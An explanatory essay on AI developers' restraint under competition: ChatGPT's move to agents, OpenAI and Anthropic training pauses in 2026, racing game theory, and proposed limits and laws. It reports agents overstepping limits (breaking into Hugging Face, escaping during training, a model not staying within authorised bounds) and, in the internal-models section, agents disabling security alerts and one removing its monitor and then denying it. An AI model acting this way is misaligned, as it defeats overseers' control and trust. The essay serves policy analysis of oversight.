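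Testing Gwern's argument about intelligence requires a different experiment. Researchers could train two models with the same computing power, one only on fixed data and the other allowed to choose its own examples and practice, then restrict both to answering questions. If the second model's answers were much better, people who prefer tools to agents would have to decide whether they object to agents in training as well as in use.

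## Have developers kept such restrictions under competition?

Developers have chosen between tools and agents without waiting for experiments like these. ChatGPT launched as a text-only chatbot and could operate a web browser less than three years later. Restrictions on training have fared better. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their training in 2026 after failing to contain their models, and OpenAI's frontier training remains offline. Whether this lasts depends on how much restraint disadvantages a company and on what its rivals do.

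### How ChatGPT became an agent

OpenAI's own announcements date each step and give a reason for it.

| Date | What was new | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT answers in text | To get feedback and learn the system's strengths and weaknesses |
| 23 March 2023 | Plugins let it look things up online, run code and use other companies' services, at first for a small group | To supply information missing from its training data and make it more useful |
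| 23 January 2025 | Operator, a separate product, clicks and types in a web browser | To save people time on everyday tasks and give businesses new ways to reach customers |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent brings Operator's browser into ChatGPT, along with a research tool | Each product lacked what the other did well |

OpenAI kept some of the original restriction at each step. The browsing plugin of 2023 could request web pages but not fill in forms. Operator's users had to approve important actions, such as placing an order, and enter passwords and payment details themselves. ChatGPT agent also needs approval for consequential actions. In 2022 users decided what to do with every answer, but by 2025 they decided only on the steps that OpenAI considered important. The break-even formula for approvals predicts that the less important steps would lose approval first, since approval is worth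 least where mistakes do the least harm.

OpenAI did not mention a rival among its reasons, although Anthropic had released a model that could operate a computer three months before Operator. Competition and customer demand would both push toward the change, and companies rarely credit a competitor in a product announcement, so these pages can't show how much each contributed.

The rule that frontier models train offline has little effect on OpenAI's appeal to customers, who still get agents that browse the live internet. According to Engadget, OpenAI also plans to keep the rule only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and has not explained how good those safeguards would have to be.

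### What OpenAI's pauses cost

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave a second reason for caution on 7 August. After testing Astra, a then-unreleased model, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most serious level in its Preparedness Framework. That framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

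OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Much of the work on Astra also had to wait for more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

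OpenAI has never published a total for what this cost. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and gave one figure, that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the activity it monitors. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the July attack at between $4 million and $15 million. The delay probably cost more than the monitoring or the investigation, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much. OpenAI continued working on products for customers throughout.

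The September pause followed the escape during a training run and lasted eleven days, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. It also led to a lasting requirement that OpenAI simulate an attack on its own systems before each frontier training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed on 28 September that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so for now it is a goal that the company sets and judges for itself.

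Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it had held back, and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

These sacrifices are real but modest compared with the pace of the industry. The two pauses total about 25 days, and neither stopped everything. OpenAI also has reason to describe its sacrifices as large, because it wants credit for them and wants rivals to follow.

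### Anthropic's weaker pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

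The change makes some sense, because if a rival is about to build the same system, a pause by one company delays the danger very little and puts the rival ahead. But when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so a rule like this lets them all continue when a careful company would most want everyone to stop.

Anthropic still held back some work later that year. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it described halting external tests of hacking ability and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In October it restricted access to the live internet. A spokesperson has since said that it delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic slowed some training after dropping its pledge, and OpenAI slowed some while its own rule was in force. These cases are too little evidence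 to show what a pledge achieves, but they suggest that a frightening incident can make a company pause work whether or not it has made one.

### Keeping the best models inside the company

By November the debate had shifted to whether some models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said the companies were struggling in tests to control unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Some insiders wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The sources are all anonymous, so it is impossible to tell how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree with them.

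In reply, OpenAI cited its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

Anthropic's first point is right. A model that never reaches customers can still write code and run experiments for the company's staff, often under weaker controls than the public version has. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who believes running models internally with their hacking safeguards off may have contributed to some of the year's incidents. In early October, two OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming for the company weakened its monitoring. One disabled alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitor and then denied it, according to Clubic. OpenAI concluded that the agents had mistaken routine instructions for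 permission.

Keeping a model internal reduces misuse by outsiders because it restricts who can use the model. It doesn't restrict what the model can access or whether it works as an assistant or an agent. If a company kept its best model internal but used it as an autonomous researcher, that system would be much less confined than a public chatbot.

The financial pressure may also be growing, because Anthropic now has public shareholders. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentions that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time the morning Mills's article appeared. Nothing shows that the article caused the fall, but executives who hold back a product will now have to explain the share price to investors.

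### Why acting alone is expensive

According to Infocom, Steven Adler's doubts about the burden of a true air gap were about a company that adopts one alone. Its researchers would have to move to the data centres or wait for somebody on site to run their experiments. Some would presumably leave for a rival that let them work from home. If every developer adopted an air gap at once, they would all slow down and none would fall behind the others.

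Acting alone also buys less safety. Suppose that five companies each have a 2 percent chance a year of letting a dangerous system escape, and that an escape harms everyone equally. The chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent.

If one company installs a perfect air gap, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent. That company bears the whole burden of the restriction and still faces most of the danger, while the other four become slightly safer without giving anything up.

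Models with open weights further weaken the case for acting alone. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it with any tools and connections they like, and the developer cannot take it back. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If closed developers restricted a worrying ability, others might be running a similar one without restrictions within half a year. The delay could still give people time to fix software flaws or prepare defences. The estimate is for general ability, so the gap in any particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter.

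### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why restraint is hard to sustain even when both sides would prefer it. Two companies each decide whether to restrain their AI systems or connect them to the live internet. The payoffs are invented, and company A's comes first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B connects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A connects** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

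If B restrains, A gets 5 by connecting and 4 by restraining. If B connects, A gets 3 by connecting and 1 by restraining. Connecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both connect and each gets 3, although each would have got 4 if both had restrained.

Now add an expected penalty of 3 for connecting.

| | B restrains | B connects |
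|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **A connects** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A now gets 4 by restraining and 2 by connecting. If B connects, A gets 1 by restraining and 0 by connecting. Restraining is therefore better for each company whatever the other does, so both restrain, get 4 and avoid the penalty for connecting.

Any expected penalty above 2 would have this effect. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, each company's best choice depends on what the other does. With a penalty of 1.5, A does better to restrain if B restrains (4 against 3.5) but better to connect if B connects (1.5 against 1). A moderate penalty can therefore be enough if each company has good reason to believe the other is complying.

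The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If an authority detects 30 percent of violations, it needs a penalty of 10 to produce an expected penalty of 3. If inspectors raise detection to 75 percent, a penalty of 4 is enough.

Companies also play this game repeatedly. Suppose that each restrains until the other connects, and then connects forever. Connecting earns 5 once and 3 in every later round, compared with a steady 4. If a company values each round at a fraction d of the round before, restraint pays when

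4 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 5 + 3d ÷ (1 − d),

which holds if d is at least one half. A company that expects the race to end soon, with one winner, will care less about later rounds. And retaliation works only against violations that somebody notices, whereas outsiders can't see whether a training run is offline.

The game does not fit 2026 perfectly, because OpenAI paused without a law requiring it to. Its payoffs must have differed from those in the first table. Another break-in would have harmed its reputation and drawn more government attention, and its leaders may have been frightened by what the agents did. Some penalty for connecting evidently exists already. It seems to grow after an incident and may shrink as memories fade.

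### More rivals and better-informed ones

Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between any number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

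Take capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses

s = 1 ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

With complete enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win, so a team benefits less from its own precautions. Cutting those precautions still raises its chance of winning as much as before.

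Knowledge has a stranger effect. For two teams, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Complete enmity (e = 1) | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. When both capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so two teams that know they are almost level take hardly any. Anthropic's revised pledge follows the same pattern, since it depends on having a significant lead. But with moderate enmity, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because a team with a comfortable lead no longer has to guard against the possibility that a rival is just behind it.

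In November, OpenAI decided to publish figures on its models' progress (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), even though they show competitors where the company stands. Pachocki, its chief scientist, thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. The racing model suggests that such openness could make a close race more dangerous if no agreement follows. However, the model leaves out agreements, and companies can hardly agree on a limit without measuring how near they are to it.

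### A shared limit on development

Pachocki's measure is log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Models began consistently solving long-open mathematics problems at around 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on this and other measurements, and cross them only after reaching a specific milestone in monitoring or understanding AI behaviour.

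Such a limit would change the game differently from a penalty, because stopping at the line would no longer mean falling behind a rival. But the measure is hard to compare across companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. If one splits it into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 104 ÷ 130 = 0.80. If the other splits it into 150, its loss per token is about 0.69, and it seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also need a shared test text that none of their models had seen in training.

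A second weakness, which matters more for agents, is that the score covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a generally favourable commentary by thezvi, notes how little the score changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. ChatGPT learned to operate a browser during that time. A limit on log-perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress, which is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements as well.

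### Does any law require isolation or approval?

No law in force appears to require developers to isolate frontier models or to get human approval for AI agents' actions in general. The closest rules cover particular decisions. Since 2018 the European Union's data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Since January 2025 California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a licensed clinician, not an AI system alone, makes the decision.

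The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, but not that they approve each action. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's rules for the most capable general models already apply and require adequate cybersecurity, but developers can decide how to provide it.

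California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives voluntary promises some legal weight. Large developers must publish a safety framework and face penalties of up to $1 million each time they violate it. This is a weak deterrent for a company that may have spent several times as much investigating a single incident. A developer can also rewrite its framework, though it must publish the change and explain why it made it.

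Stronger measures are still proposals. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions calls to ban superintelligence, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for 20-year prison terms.

### Where a penalty could come from

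Liability would make developers pay for harm they cause, without anyone having to specify which precautions they should take. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that companies already face "incredible" civil and criminal liability if their models do damage, though he also dismisses the current fears as a distraction. Nvidia sells chips to these companies, so he has an interest in their growth. Liability deters developers only if victims can identify them, and Hugging Face at first did not know whose agent had attacked it. It also fails for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A law can also set its threshold too high. Tom's Hardware criticises a bill proposed by Anthropic that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, which the July break-in probably did not approach.

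A legal duty to isolate dangerous training runs would apply before any harm occurred, but inspectors would need to check compliance. Checking a physical air gap is easier than checking the logical isolation that companies prefer, because inspectors can trace cables, whereas software settings may change soon after a visit.

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could help with detection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Chan wants independent checks because "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". In terms of the game, evaluators raise the chance of getting caught, but they can't impose a fine themselves, so it stays at zero unless a law or public anger supplies one. A company that invites evaluators in can also restrict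 what they see or publish.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. It may help mainly by giving the companies shared expectations, which, judging by the game, are useful if some moderate penalty already exists. It would do little to stop a company that had decided to break it quietly.

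Domestic rules also don't bind developers in other countries. According to Forlini, Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries". In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which by the US account included a channel for reporting incidents. A country where an agent had escaped could use such a channel to warn the other. Neither government has agreed to limit what its companies build or connect, and a treaty that set such limits would need some way to inspect data centres that both countries treat as secret.

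### The case against limits

Rivalry with China is the objection that American companies and officials raise most often. A rule that binds only American developers puts them in the position of the company that restrains itself alone and gets 1 while its rival gets 5. Several of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so users would also have a ready alternative during a long American pause.

How much this matters depends on what the rule restricts. Twenty-five days of partial pauses would use up about a fifth of a four-month lead, even if they stopped all progress. Training offline causes less delay than pausing, and some of the same security makes it harder for a foreign state to steal the weights. Such a theft would end the lead much faster than a delay would. A ban on selling agents would matter more, because customers could see at once what they were missing.

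Restrictions also harm people who never appear in an incident report. Mills mentions that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. If models like that can speed up medicine too, some patients will die because of a delay. But the mathematician got the benefit without the model being released. When a company keeps a model internal, outsiders lose the choice of which problems it works on.

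Restrictions can also hurt defenders, and can leave everyone less safe if they limit honest users more than the system they are meant to contain. Fortune reported in July that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-source model while fighting off OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on American models had hindered its defence. The attacking agents were running without such safeguards.

Finally, limits on release concentrate power. If two or three companies keep the most capable systems for their own use, they alone decide what those systems do, and the public has to take their word for how well the systems are confined. This objection is stronger against internal-only models than against offline training, because a developer can cut a model off from the internet during training and still let outsiders examine it, and eventually use it, under whatever restrictions the evidence supports.
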